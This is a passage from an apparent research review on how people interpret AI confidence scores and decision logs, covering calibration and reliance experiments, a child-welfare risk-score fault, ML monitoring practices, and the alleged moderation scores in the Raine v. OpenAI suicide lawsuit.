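Ana ends up with 54 + 30 = 84 correct decisions, 6 more than the model alone. Ben ends up with 54 + 20 = 74, 4 fewer than the model alone. They are equally skilled overall and use the same scores in the same way, but the applications that are difficult for Ben are also difficult for the model. The rule improves on the model alone only if the person is right on more than 60% of the low-scoring cases. The same condition applies to a router that escalates uncertain requests to a second model.

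### Does calibrating the model change what people do?

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) compared calibrated and uncalibrated versions of the same models. In one experiment, 150 people each saw 20 rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers. Isotonic regression had reduced the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans.

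Participants behaved almost the same with either version. The correlation between the model's predictions and participants' actions rose slightly for rain and fell slightly for loans, and their stated trust didn't change significantly. This may be because the original models were off by only 6 to 9 percentage points on average, an error that people answering on a five-point scale can hardly react to.

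Another adjustment did change behaviour. According to prospect theory, people judging risks treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. The team compensated by making the calibrated scores more extreme. Their formula turns a calibrated 80% into about 94%, and 10% into about 5%. In both experiments, participants' actions then followed the predictions more closely than with ordinary calibrated scores, although their stated trust again stayed the same.

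Participants followed the model more closely, but this doesn't show that they made better decisions, because following a wrong forecast also raises the correlation. The adjusted numbers are also deliberately miscalibrated. If an operator showed them to reviewers and stored them in the log, anyone who later read 94% as a probability would be wrong by 14 percentage points.

People can learn to correct misleading scores themselves if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a brief animation of coloured dots and an AI's claim about which colour was more common, with a confidence score. Participants had to judge whether the AI was right. Unknown to them, there were equal numbers of each colour, so the score was the only useful information. The AI was right half the time. The researchers didn't reveal how its scores were distorted, but participants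 learned after each of 50 trials whether their judgement had been correct:

| AI's scores | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers model the learning with the equation

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

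where $c$ is the AI's stated confidence and $v$ is the participant's own estimate that the AI is right. The number $b$ represents general trust in the AI and $w$ represents how strongly the participant reacts to the score. After each trial, both change in proportion to how surprising the outcome was. The model suggests that participants began by assuming that the AI was right about 65% of the time when it reported 50%.

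When scores were too high or too low, participants mostly had to change $b$. When scores were reversed, they had to make $w$ negative, and 44% of the participants who saw reversed scores never learned to do this. By the end, their average $w$ was close to zero, so they were practically ignoring the score. Reversed scores also occur in practice, as with the X-rays in the vLLM router.

The experiment's conditions were unusually good for learning. An ideal observer could have judged 97% of the AI's answers correctly from the scores alone, and few real scores separate right answers from wrong ones so well. Participants also found out the truth within seconds, whereas someone who reviews flagged requests may never find out what a user intended.

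Telling people about miscalibration is not a simple substitute for feedback. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people who were told about it trusted an overconfident AI less, but they also trusted an underconfident one less. Average trust in the underconfident AI's predictions fell from 4.99 to 4.42, when it should have risen, because an underconfident AI is right more often than its scores suggest.

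Confident errors can also do lasting damage. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) gave participants ten well-calibrated answers, then five that were confidently wrong, then 45 more calibrated ones. The five errors reduced participants' trust and their later performance with the AI. Correct answers given with low confidence did much less harm. Reviewers might respond similarly to guard models' confident errors.

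### People adopt the AI's confidence

Displayed scores also affect how sure people are of their own judgement. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people each make 120 income predictions, first 40 alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time, with an average confidence of 80.4%, while participants were right about 64% of the time.

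While working with the AI, participants' confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's average confidence. Part of the shift remained after they stopped working with it. The shift occurred even among participants who only watched the AI decide, and was weaker among those who found out after each case whether they had been right. Every participant saw the AI's scores, so we can't tell how much confidence would have changed through practice alone. But practice is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because accuracy did not improve and some of the most confident participants became less confident.

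The shift was harmful for most people. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to the AI made them more overconfident. More confident participants were slightly more accurate in the first stage, with a correlation of 0.17, but there was no significant correlation in the later stages. When the AI was an adviser, participants with poorly calibrated confidence also rejected more of its correct answers.

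*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also found that people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Their confidence did not differ according to whether they got an explanation of the AI's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or no explanation.

These results are a reason for caution when a decision record has two confidence fields, one for the classifier and one for a human reviewer. If the reviewer saw the classifier's score of 0.90 before entering her own 90%, her entry is weak evidence that the classifier was right. An operator who wants an independent second opinion should ask the reviewer for it before showing her the score.

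### Medical decisions

Most of these participants were laypeople, but *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports an experiment on 28 American healthcare professionals, about 60% of them radiologists. The professionals classified ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant, with ten images per round. They began without help, then received suggestions from an AI that was 81% accurate overall. Later rounds added probabilities, the location of the suspected tumour, and areas of high and low confidence.

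Compared with showing no score, showing a score below 90% alongside a suggestion reduced clinicians' trust by 0.16 points and their agreement by 0.19 points on a five-point scale. Clinicians also took longer to decide. According to the paper's summary, higher scores substantially increased trust, but the increase in its results table was 0.10 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.169).

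Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that high scores led clinicians to rely too much on the AI, which reduced their accuracy. The table lists a significant drop of 1.5 percentage points for high scores and a non-significant drop of 8.7 points for low ones. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the estimates for high and low scores are about equally precise for the other three outcomes. Most likely, the two drops were swapped, and the loss with high scores was 8.7 points. Even then, the cause would be uncertain, because the rounds always came in the same order and the AI's score depended on the image, so clinicians may have reacted to difficult images as well as to low scores.

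The added explanations didn't make the task significantly less demanding. The round that first showed the tumour's location significantly increased stress.

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six interface designs for a diabetes meal-planning task, with 18 people using each. Everyone answered 20 questions, first alone, then with the AI's suggestion and finally with one of the designs. Across all 2,160 answers, the AI was right 77.5% of the time. Participants were right 64.6% of the time on their own and 67.5% after seeing its suggestion, so they would have done 10 percentage points better by always following it.

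The paper emphasises over-reliance on the AI, which was common. When the AI was wrong, participants abandoned 94 of the 203 answers they had initially got right. But they also under-relied on it. When the AI was right, they corrected only 200 of their 481 wrong answers and abandoned 62 right ones. An interface that only made people more suspicious of the AI would have reduced over-reliance but worsened under-reliance.

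In one design, participants saw both the AI's confidence and their own. Their accuracy improved significantly (p = 0.004), while their average trust fell slightly, from 5.2 to 5.0, which was not significant. However, Chen and colleagues tested each design separately, so the result doesn't show that this design was better than the other five. They also attribute better decisions to the text explanations in their summary, but to the visual ones in their detailed results.

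### Scores compared with explanations

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. In their first experiment, 27 master's students worked on up to 16 visual puzzles, each a pattern with a missing panel. They answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Only the explanation made participants more confident, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

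The students knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, but the paper's breakdown of 206 trials implies that it was right on only about 52% of them. Had the students followed it every time, they would have done barely better than they did. A general accuracy figure, like a calibration figure, can be misleading when the cases are harder than the ones used to calculate it.

Two larger experiments gave separate groups of 20 students different kinds of help. The researchers chose ten questions so that the AI was right on exactly six. In the visual version, accuracy was 24.6% without the AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, and no extra information was significantly better than the bare answer. The other version used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. These are the results for five of the groups (the accuracy in the first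 row is calculated from the other two figures):

| Task and help | AI's right answers followed | AI's errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual, answer and written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual, answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, answer and written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic, answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

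On the logic questions, a language model's explanations helped students accept right answers and catch errors. This is plausible because a reader can check a written argument step by step, while a verbal description of a visual pattern is hard to compare with the picture. The model's probabilities didn't help on the logic questions, partly because wrong answers often got very high probabilities.

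On the visual puzzles, students didn't fully use the information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with the students' 60.5%, if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever the AI's top two probabilities were far apart and otherwise kept the student's answer. They applied this rule to existing answers after the experiment, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

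People with expertise in the task can do better. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 experienced trivia players in 24 tournament games. In one part of the game, a team gave its own answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI teammates, and then settled on a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen AI teammate's answers 59.4%, and the teams' final answers 81.7%. Someone who always knew which AI teammate to trust would have been right only 77.6% of the time.

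Confidence scores contributed little to this success. They only weakly predicted whether teams changed their answer. One of the researchers watched recordings of the discussions and noted the reasons teams gave. Teams cited a score in 2.2% of decisions, and 52.3% of those decisions were right. That is at most a few dozen decisions, but the result makes sense because the 16 AI systems came from different developers and their scores were not on a common scale. In one game, the AI with a score of 93% answered carbon, while the one with 87% correctly answered nitrogen.

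Explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question were more useful, and teams that had them abandoned wrong answers 12% more often. But teams were also more likely to choose an explanation if it contained quotations, although the coherence of its reasoning was a better guide to whether the answer was right. Gor and colleagues didn't assign explanations at random, so stronger AI systems may have written better ones.

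### Why the results disagree

The results differ partly because the experiments varied in how much knowledge the people and the AI each had. The trivia organisers wrote questions on which people and AI systems had different weaknesses, so the teams could often correct the AI, as Ana could. On the visual puzzles, students working alone were right less than a quarter of the time, so most of the possible improvement came from having the AI's answer at all. In the 2020 income task, people and the model were about equally accurate and had largely the same facts, so a confidence score could add little.

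The scores also differed in quality. A score can't help people if it is as high for wrong answers as for right ones, which was nearly the case on the logic questions. If a score is higher for right answers but consistently too high or too low, people can learn from feedback to adjust for it. Without feedback or a warning, they have no reason to adjust. Better calibration wouldn't help Ben if the same applications stayed above 0.8, because his problem is his own accuracy on the rest.

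How people react to a confidence score may also depend on what is being judged. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) tested five levels of confidence in a lie-detection task, with an AI that was right either 54% or 89% of the time. People wrongly rejected confident judgements that someone was lying. A reviewer might be similarly reluctant to accept a safety router's high score for "harmful", although flagging a request is not quite the same as accusing someone of lying.

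### What the experiments leave untested

Nearly all of these experiments showed people the score while they were making a decision. None asked participants to work out from a week-old record why a router had sent a request to a restricted model. A person reading a log already knows which path the router took and may know that it led to a complaint, and either fact could change how they interpret a score of 0.90.

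The AI in these experiments was typically wrong on between a fifth and a half of the cases, often enough for participants to stay alert, whereas a reviewer may have to find one harmful request among a hundred. Most participants were online workers or students who spent less than an hour on an unfamiliar task, so the results don't show how someone would use the same scores after a year on the job.

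## How operators use logged scores and decision records

People who run routers use logs for at least four purposes. A reviewer may need to decide what to do with a flagged request, and an engineer may want to know whether a threshold is in the right place. When something goes wrong, the engineer searches the log for the cause. Months or years later, lawyers or investigators may use it to establish what the company knew. A log that works well for one purpose can be nearly useless for another, because each requires something besides the score:

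| Use | Question | What the operator needs besides the score |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding a live case | Should this request go through? | the request and its context |
| Tuning a threshold | At what score should the router switch paths? | outcomes on both sides of the threshold |
| Finding the cause of a failure | What changed, and when? | inputs, versions and settings at the time |
| Proving what was known | What did the software detect, and who saw it? | the original scores and a record of who opened them |

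### Deciding live cases

Some of the best evidence on live decisions comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines what staff there did when a technical fault gave them wrong scores.

Hotline workers decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. In August 2016 the county introduced software that showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. Two models estimated how likely each child was to be removed from home and how likely someone was to call about the child again. The software sorted these estimates into 20 ranks and displayed the highest rank for any child in the report, so a score of 18 did not mean a 90% probability. If a child scored 18 or more for removal, the software also displayed a "mandatory screen-in" flag, and the worker needed a supervisor's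 approval to decide against investigating.

Some time after the launch, it emerged that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the models' inputs. The researchers compared the scores on the workers' screens with the scores the software should have shown. Most were equal or close, but some reports had a flag by mistake and others lacked one they should have had. The analysis covers 11,802 reports in which the worker had a choice:

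| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Flag warranted, before the software | 58% |
| Flag warranted, after the launch | 71% |
| Flag displayed, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
| Flag displayed by mistake | 57% |

Workers overrode 43% of the mistaken flags and 34% of all flags. Because the 34% includes the mistaken flags, the override rates for mistaken and correct flags must have differed by more than 9 points. Workers still investigated more than half of the reports with a mistaken flag.

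Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since social workers provided services in more than half of the investigated cases with underestimated scores, but in only 15% of the others in that range. Scores that were too high made little difference to workers' decisions except in the top range. Perhaps an alarming entry in a family's file gives a worker a definite reason to distrust a low score, while nothing in particular stands out in the file when a score is too high.

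Among reports that warranted a flag, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. This is hard to reconcile with the other results. If the flag caused the rise from 58% to 71%, workers should have investigated closer to 58% of the reports that wrongly lacked it. Errors that large were rare, so the rates at low scores may be imprecise. Workers may also have decided many of these cases without paying much attention to the score, which is not quite the same as detecting that it was wrong.

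"Wrong" here also means only that the score differed from what the software would have calculated with the right inputs. A family flagged by mistake might have had a correct score of 17, one rank below the threshold.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they could still consult the original information. They had heard the call and could look up hundreds of items in the county's records, including those the software had read as zeros. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software existed. The study is retrospective, so it can't separate these influences or show how people trained with the score from the start would behave.

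A reviewer who sees only "0.90, self-harm" in a log cannot tell whether the score is wrong. She would need at least the text of the request, which many router logs leave out, and often facts about the user that no classifier received.

Security analysts, who watch an organisation's networks for attacks, describe the same need. Their work resembles the review of a safety router's flags. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) is based on about 14 months of fieldwork in a large university's security operations centre, where most of the analysts were students. The analysts read alerts, gathered evidence from logs and other tools, decided whether the activity was harmless or needed escalation, and recorded the result. They used both formal procedures and local knowledge of the university's systems, users and recurring alerts.

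In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), security practitioners said that without such knowledge they often can't tell whether an alert is a false positive. One said that an alert's priority and meaning can change completely depending on what the affected machine is for. The nurse's question about morphine also means something different when it comes from a hospital's account.

The practitioners also complained that analysts often don't document in their reports how they considered other explanations, such as a false alarm. Router records can have the same gap. If a reviewer writes only "confirmed", nobody can tell later whether she checked the request or simply agreed with the score.

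These studies are about context, not confidence scores. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes showing analysts calibrated confidence, but its findings come from simulation. It leaves a test with 40 people, 25 of them students, for future work. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) covers 17 organisations, but it compares practitioners' perceptions of language models with an assessment of the models' risks and doesn't study how analysts act on a score.

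### Tuning a threshold

A router's log may contain millions of scores, but it is of limited use for choosing a threshold because it usually lacks the outcome of the path the router didn't take. If a safety router blocks every request that scores above 0.80, operators can't tell from its log what would have happened to the requests between 0.80 and 0.90 under a threshold of 0.90.

Engineers who run other kinds of classifiers have this problem too. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banks, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. In three of the groups, people said that their system's interventions hid the outcomes they needed. For example, a system that intervenes early with people at risk can prevent the event it predicted, which makes a correct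 prediction look like a false alarm.

Two groups got around this by using control traffic, a small share of cases where their models made predictions but the company deliberately did not act on them. Others couldn't do this because of regulations or the risk to the business.

Control traffic also provides information slowly. Suppose the blocking router's log has 400 requests with scores between 0.80 and 0.90, and the operator lets a random 5% of them through. If 2 of these 20 requests turn out to be harmful, the best estimate of the harmful share is 10%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. For a safety router, this method also means answering requests that may be dangerous. Having people label a sample of blocked requests is safer, although a label is a judgement about the request rather than an observed outcome. Cost routers are much easier to tune because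 the operator can use some extra computation to run the small model in the background on requests that went to the large one and compare the answers.

Four of the seven groups tracked what their systems did with the predictions, such as how often the systems intervened. Two used these figures to find thresholds that nobody had adjusted after the model improved. A router's threshold can also become outdated when the operator updates or recalibrates the classifier.

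Leest and colleagues also found that data scientists and business staff disagreed about what counts as correct. Data scientists tended to accept a model if its predictions matched the frequencies in the population. Business staff judged it by the company's needs, such as whether the threshold produced the desired number of actions. Suppose a safety router's reviewers can handle 500 requests a day, and a new jailbreak doubles the number of harmful requests. A well-calibrated classifier would send many more requests to review. Raising the threshold would bring the queue back to 500, which could look like a success on a chart of daily reviews, but more harmful requests would get through.

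The closest the groups came to describing a calibration check was comparing the share of positive predictions with an expected rate. One team expected about 5% and would treat a jump to 20% as a sign that something had gone wrong with either the population or the model. This check is useful, but like an expected calibration error (ECE) calculated with a single bin, it misses errors that cancel out.

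### Finding the cause of a failure

In six of the seven focus groups, engineers mainly watched the model's predictions, mostly as totals and distributions over time. These can show that something has changed, but many causes can produce the same shift. A safety router's average score might rise because of an attack, a school holiday, a new classifier or a broken input. One practitioner told Leest and colleagues that the hard part is that the numbers "naturally go up or down".

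Five groups also tracked the inputs that reached their models, for example by counting missing values. That check would probably not have caught the fault at the child-welfare hotline, where the inputs were zeros rather than missing values, and zero is an ordinary number of previous reports about a family. An engineer could have noticed the fault by comparing the share of zeros with the share in the training data, or by comparing a sample of inputs with the county's own records.

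The hotline also shows why a log should keep the inputs and score from the time of the decision. Recalculating the score later with repaired queries gives the number the worker should have seen, not the one she saw. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study the workers' reactions only because both numbers existed. No one is known to have found the fault through the workers' overrides. The researchers suggest that staff might have noticed it if the software had displayed its inputs, but that they might also have trusted those inputs and stopped consulting the records themselves.

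Most teams in the focus groups traced faults by hand. The group with the most advanced monitoring described "a pretty busy two weeks" spent on a rise in false positives caused by a configuration change early in the data processing. Another team found after a few months that one of its filters had been removing a quarter of its data. The first alert often came from a person. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," said one practitioner, whose team relied on others to report strange outputs.

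An engineer needs version records to interpret an old score, but only one group, the same advanced one, was recorded as capturing the version of its decision settings. One of its members said that "no one goes ahead and automatically correlates it" with changes in the predictions. A router's dashboard could do this with little extra work by marking every change of classifier, threshold and temperature on the chart of scores. If false positives rose within an hour of a marked change, the engineer would know to check that change first.

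The groups reported that broad monitoring produces many false alarms. One team therefore reacted only when several signals changed together, such as a rise in missing values for one input and a shift in the predictions. Some also split their figures by country or type of customer. After one shift, errors had changed in every subgroup, though in different directions, which suggested an internal fault rather than an event in one market. The cause turned out to be an outage in a system that supplied the data.

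In the focus groups, practitioners described their own work. Leest and colleagues didn't watch anyone investigate a failure or examine dashboards and incident tickets, so these accounts may make the work sound more orderly than it is. Most of the teams ran models for tasks like detecting fraud or recommending products, not language-model routers.

Engineers who work with language-model agents read only a few individual records. An agent's trace, a log of its reasoning, the tools it used and the results it got, can run to thousands of tokens. According to *Insights Generator* (2026), which presents a method for finding patterns across many traces, engineers usually begin with evaluation results that mark failed runs, open a few of those traces and form a hypothesis. Failures that trigger no error rarely appear on their dashboards. In one of the paper's examples, the same pattern occurred in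 94 of 112 incorrect runs that used Python.

A few failed cases may suggest an explanation, but they are not enough to test it. Suppose an operator opens ten complaints about a safety router and finds that eight of the requests scored above 0.95. She might conclude that the classifier is unreliable at very high scores. But if 80% of all flagged requests score above 0.95, the complaints match the overall rate and are no evidence that high scores are especially unreliable. To test her explanation, she would also have to open requests that the router handled well.

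*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises several other studies of people who oversee agents. In interviews, 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checking and rules of thumb, not full review. In another study, four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of what the assistant had produced. In three user studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that basic traces were cumbersome for checking an agent's work. A new interface designed to help people find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. An improved log viewer for a router might likewise satisfy operators without helping them find more faults.

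### Raine v. OpenAI

Logged scores have become evidence in a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents filed their original *Complaint* against OpenAI in a San Francisco court on August 26, 2025. The amended version, the *First Amended Complaint*, states that OpenAI's moderation software analysed every message and image he sent and gave it probability scores for categories such as self-harm. It makes these allegations:

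| Item | Alleged figure |
|---|---|
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged messages with a score above 50% | 181 |
| Flagged messages with a score above 90% | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week in December 2024 | 2 to 3 |
| Flagged messages per week by April 2025 | over 20 |
| Self-harm score of the last image, which showed preparations for his suicide | 0% |
| Conversations stopped by OpenAI's systems | none |

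OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued in a November 25 court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot that he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts several years before he first used it. Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, reports that the company also argued that Adam used the product improperly and broke its terms of service. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and said Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI programmed it to act.

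OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the Raine family's original complaint quoted selected parts of the conversations without enough context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal. A December 17 update says that the family wants only some of them to stay sealed and that OpenAI will follow the court's decision. In April 2026, Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that another death case against OpenAI in California's state courts had been consolidated with a dozen others. The article does not say whether the Raine case is among them. None of these documents reports a ruling on the family's allegations.

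If the figures are accurate, they are good evidence that OpenAI's software repeatedly detected messages about self-harm. Of the 377 flagged messages, 196 scored 50% or less, so the software flagged some messages at fairly low scores. If the scores were calibrated for conversations like these, at least about 100 of the other 181 messages would have concerned self-harm (158 × 0.5 + 23 × 0.9). The scores describe only the content of the messages, so a 90% score for "self-harm" doesn't mean a 90% chance that the writer will attempt suicide.

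The increase from 2 or 3 flagged messages a week to over 20 is also ambiguous. The complaint alleges that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, so the share of flagged messages may have changed little. A system that tracks only the share could have missed the increase. But more than 20 such messages a week from one teenager would be alarming to a safety team, whatever else he wrote.

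The score of 0% for the last image suggests the opposite weakness, that a classifier judging each image separately can miss what would be obvious to anyone who had read the conversation. The complaint alleges that the system had months of context by then, and that OpenAI's technology could analyse whole conversations for signs of a crisis. Its claim that such an analysis "would have revealed" warning signs is about what the technology could have found, not what it recorded.

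In the paragraphs with these figures, the plaintiffs also don't explain how they obtained the scores. The scores might come from OpenAI's stored logs, or someone might have run the messages through the company's public moderation service after his death. Only stored scores would be direct evidence of what the software detected at the time. Later scores could come from a different version of the software, so the law firm's count of messages above 90% might differ from the count in OpenAI's log.

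The passage on monitoring alleges that OpenAI could have sent messages to human reviewers, but it doesn't identify an employee who read Adam's messages or saw his scores. To show that someone did, the plaintiffs would need other records, such as alerts, review queues or a log of who opened the account. A lack of such records wouldn't necessarily clear the company, because it may have chosen to build software to detect people at risk and have nobody see the results.

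The complaint has other evidence about what staff knew in general. It quotes an August 2025 post in which OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations and said it had learned this over time. This is more direct evidence of human knowledge than any number of automated flags, because people at the company wrote it. But the post came out four months after Adam's death and doesn't include the date the company learned of the problem.

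The log alone can't show whether OpenAI should have intervened. The complaint points out that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted books and song lyrics. This is a strong argument that the company had the means to stop a conversation, but it doesn't show how accurately the software could identify people in danger. Judging a rule such as "a person reviews any account with 20 self-harm flags in a week" requires knowing how many other users reached that number and how many of them were at risk, which can't be learned from the figures for one user who was selected because he died.

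A low threshold for human review still makes sense, because an unnecessary review takes some of a reviewer's time and intrudes on a user's privacy, while a missed case can end in a death. Even if only one such account in 50 belonged to someone in immediate danger, it would be easy to defend reviewing all 50. Automatically ending all 50 conversations would be harder to justify, since some of those users might lose a source of support.

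OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals to help also needs careful interpretation. It shows that ChatGPT often gave appropriate advice, but not that the advice had any effect or that the rest of each reply was safe. The complaint counts 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, and some of these could well be in the same messages as the referrals. A court will have to read the conversations to interpret either number.

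### How far this evidence applies to router logs

None of these studies observed operators reading a router's confidence log, so how operators use these logs has to be inferred from other jobs. The studies also didn't observe content moderators, whose work may be the closest match to reviewing a safety router's flags.

The hotline study is most relevant to live review, because trained staff worked with a score and a threshold and could override the result in real cases. It is still weak evidence about routers that hide the request from the reviewer, since the hotline workers' success probably depended on seeing the original information. They also handled one report at a time, with a child's safety at stake, while someone who clears hundreds of flagged prompts in a shift may look much less closely.

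The focus groups are a reasonable guide to what engineers *say* they monitor for tuning and fault-finding. Router teams have similar tools and pressures, so they probably also watch totals more than individual scores and seldom connect a shift to a version change. The studies of agent traces are a weaker guide. A router's record may have only a dozen fields, so operators might read it more completely than a long trace. But a busy router produces so many records that operators can open only a tiny fraction.

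A direct study would not be difficult to run. Researchers could give operators a realistic log with a hidden fault, such as a changed threshold or a classifier update that raised all the scores, and show the confidence scores to only half of them. The researchers would record which entries and fields each operator opened, how long the search took, and whether the operator found the real cause or settled on a plausible wrong one.
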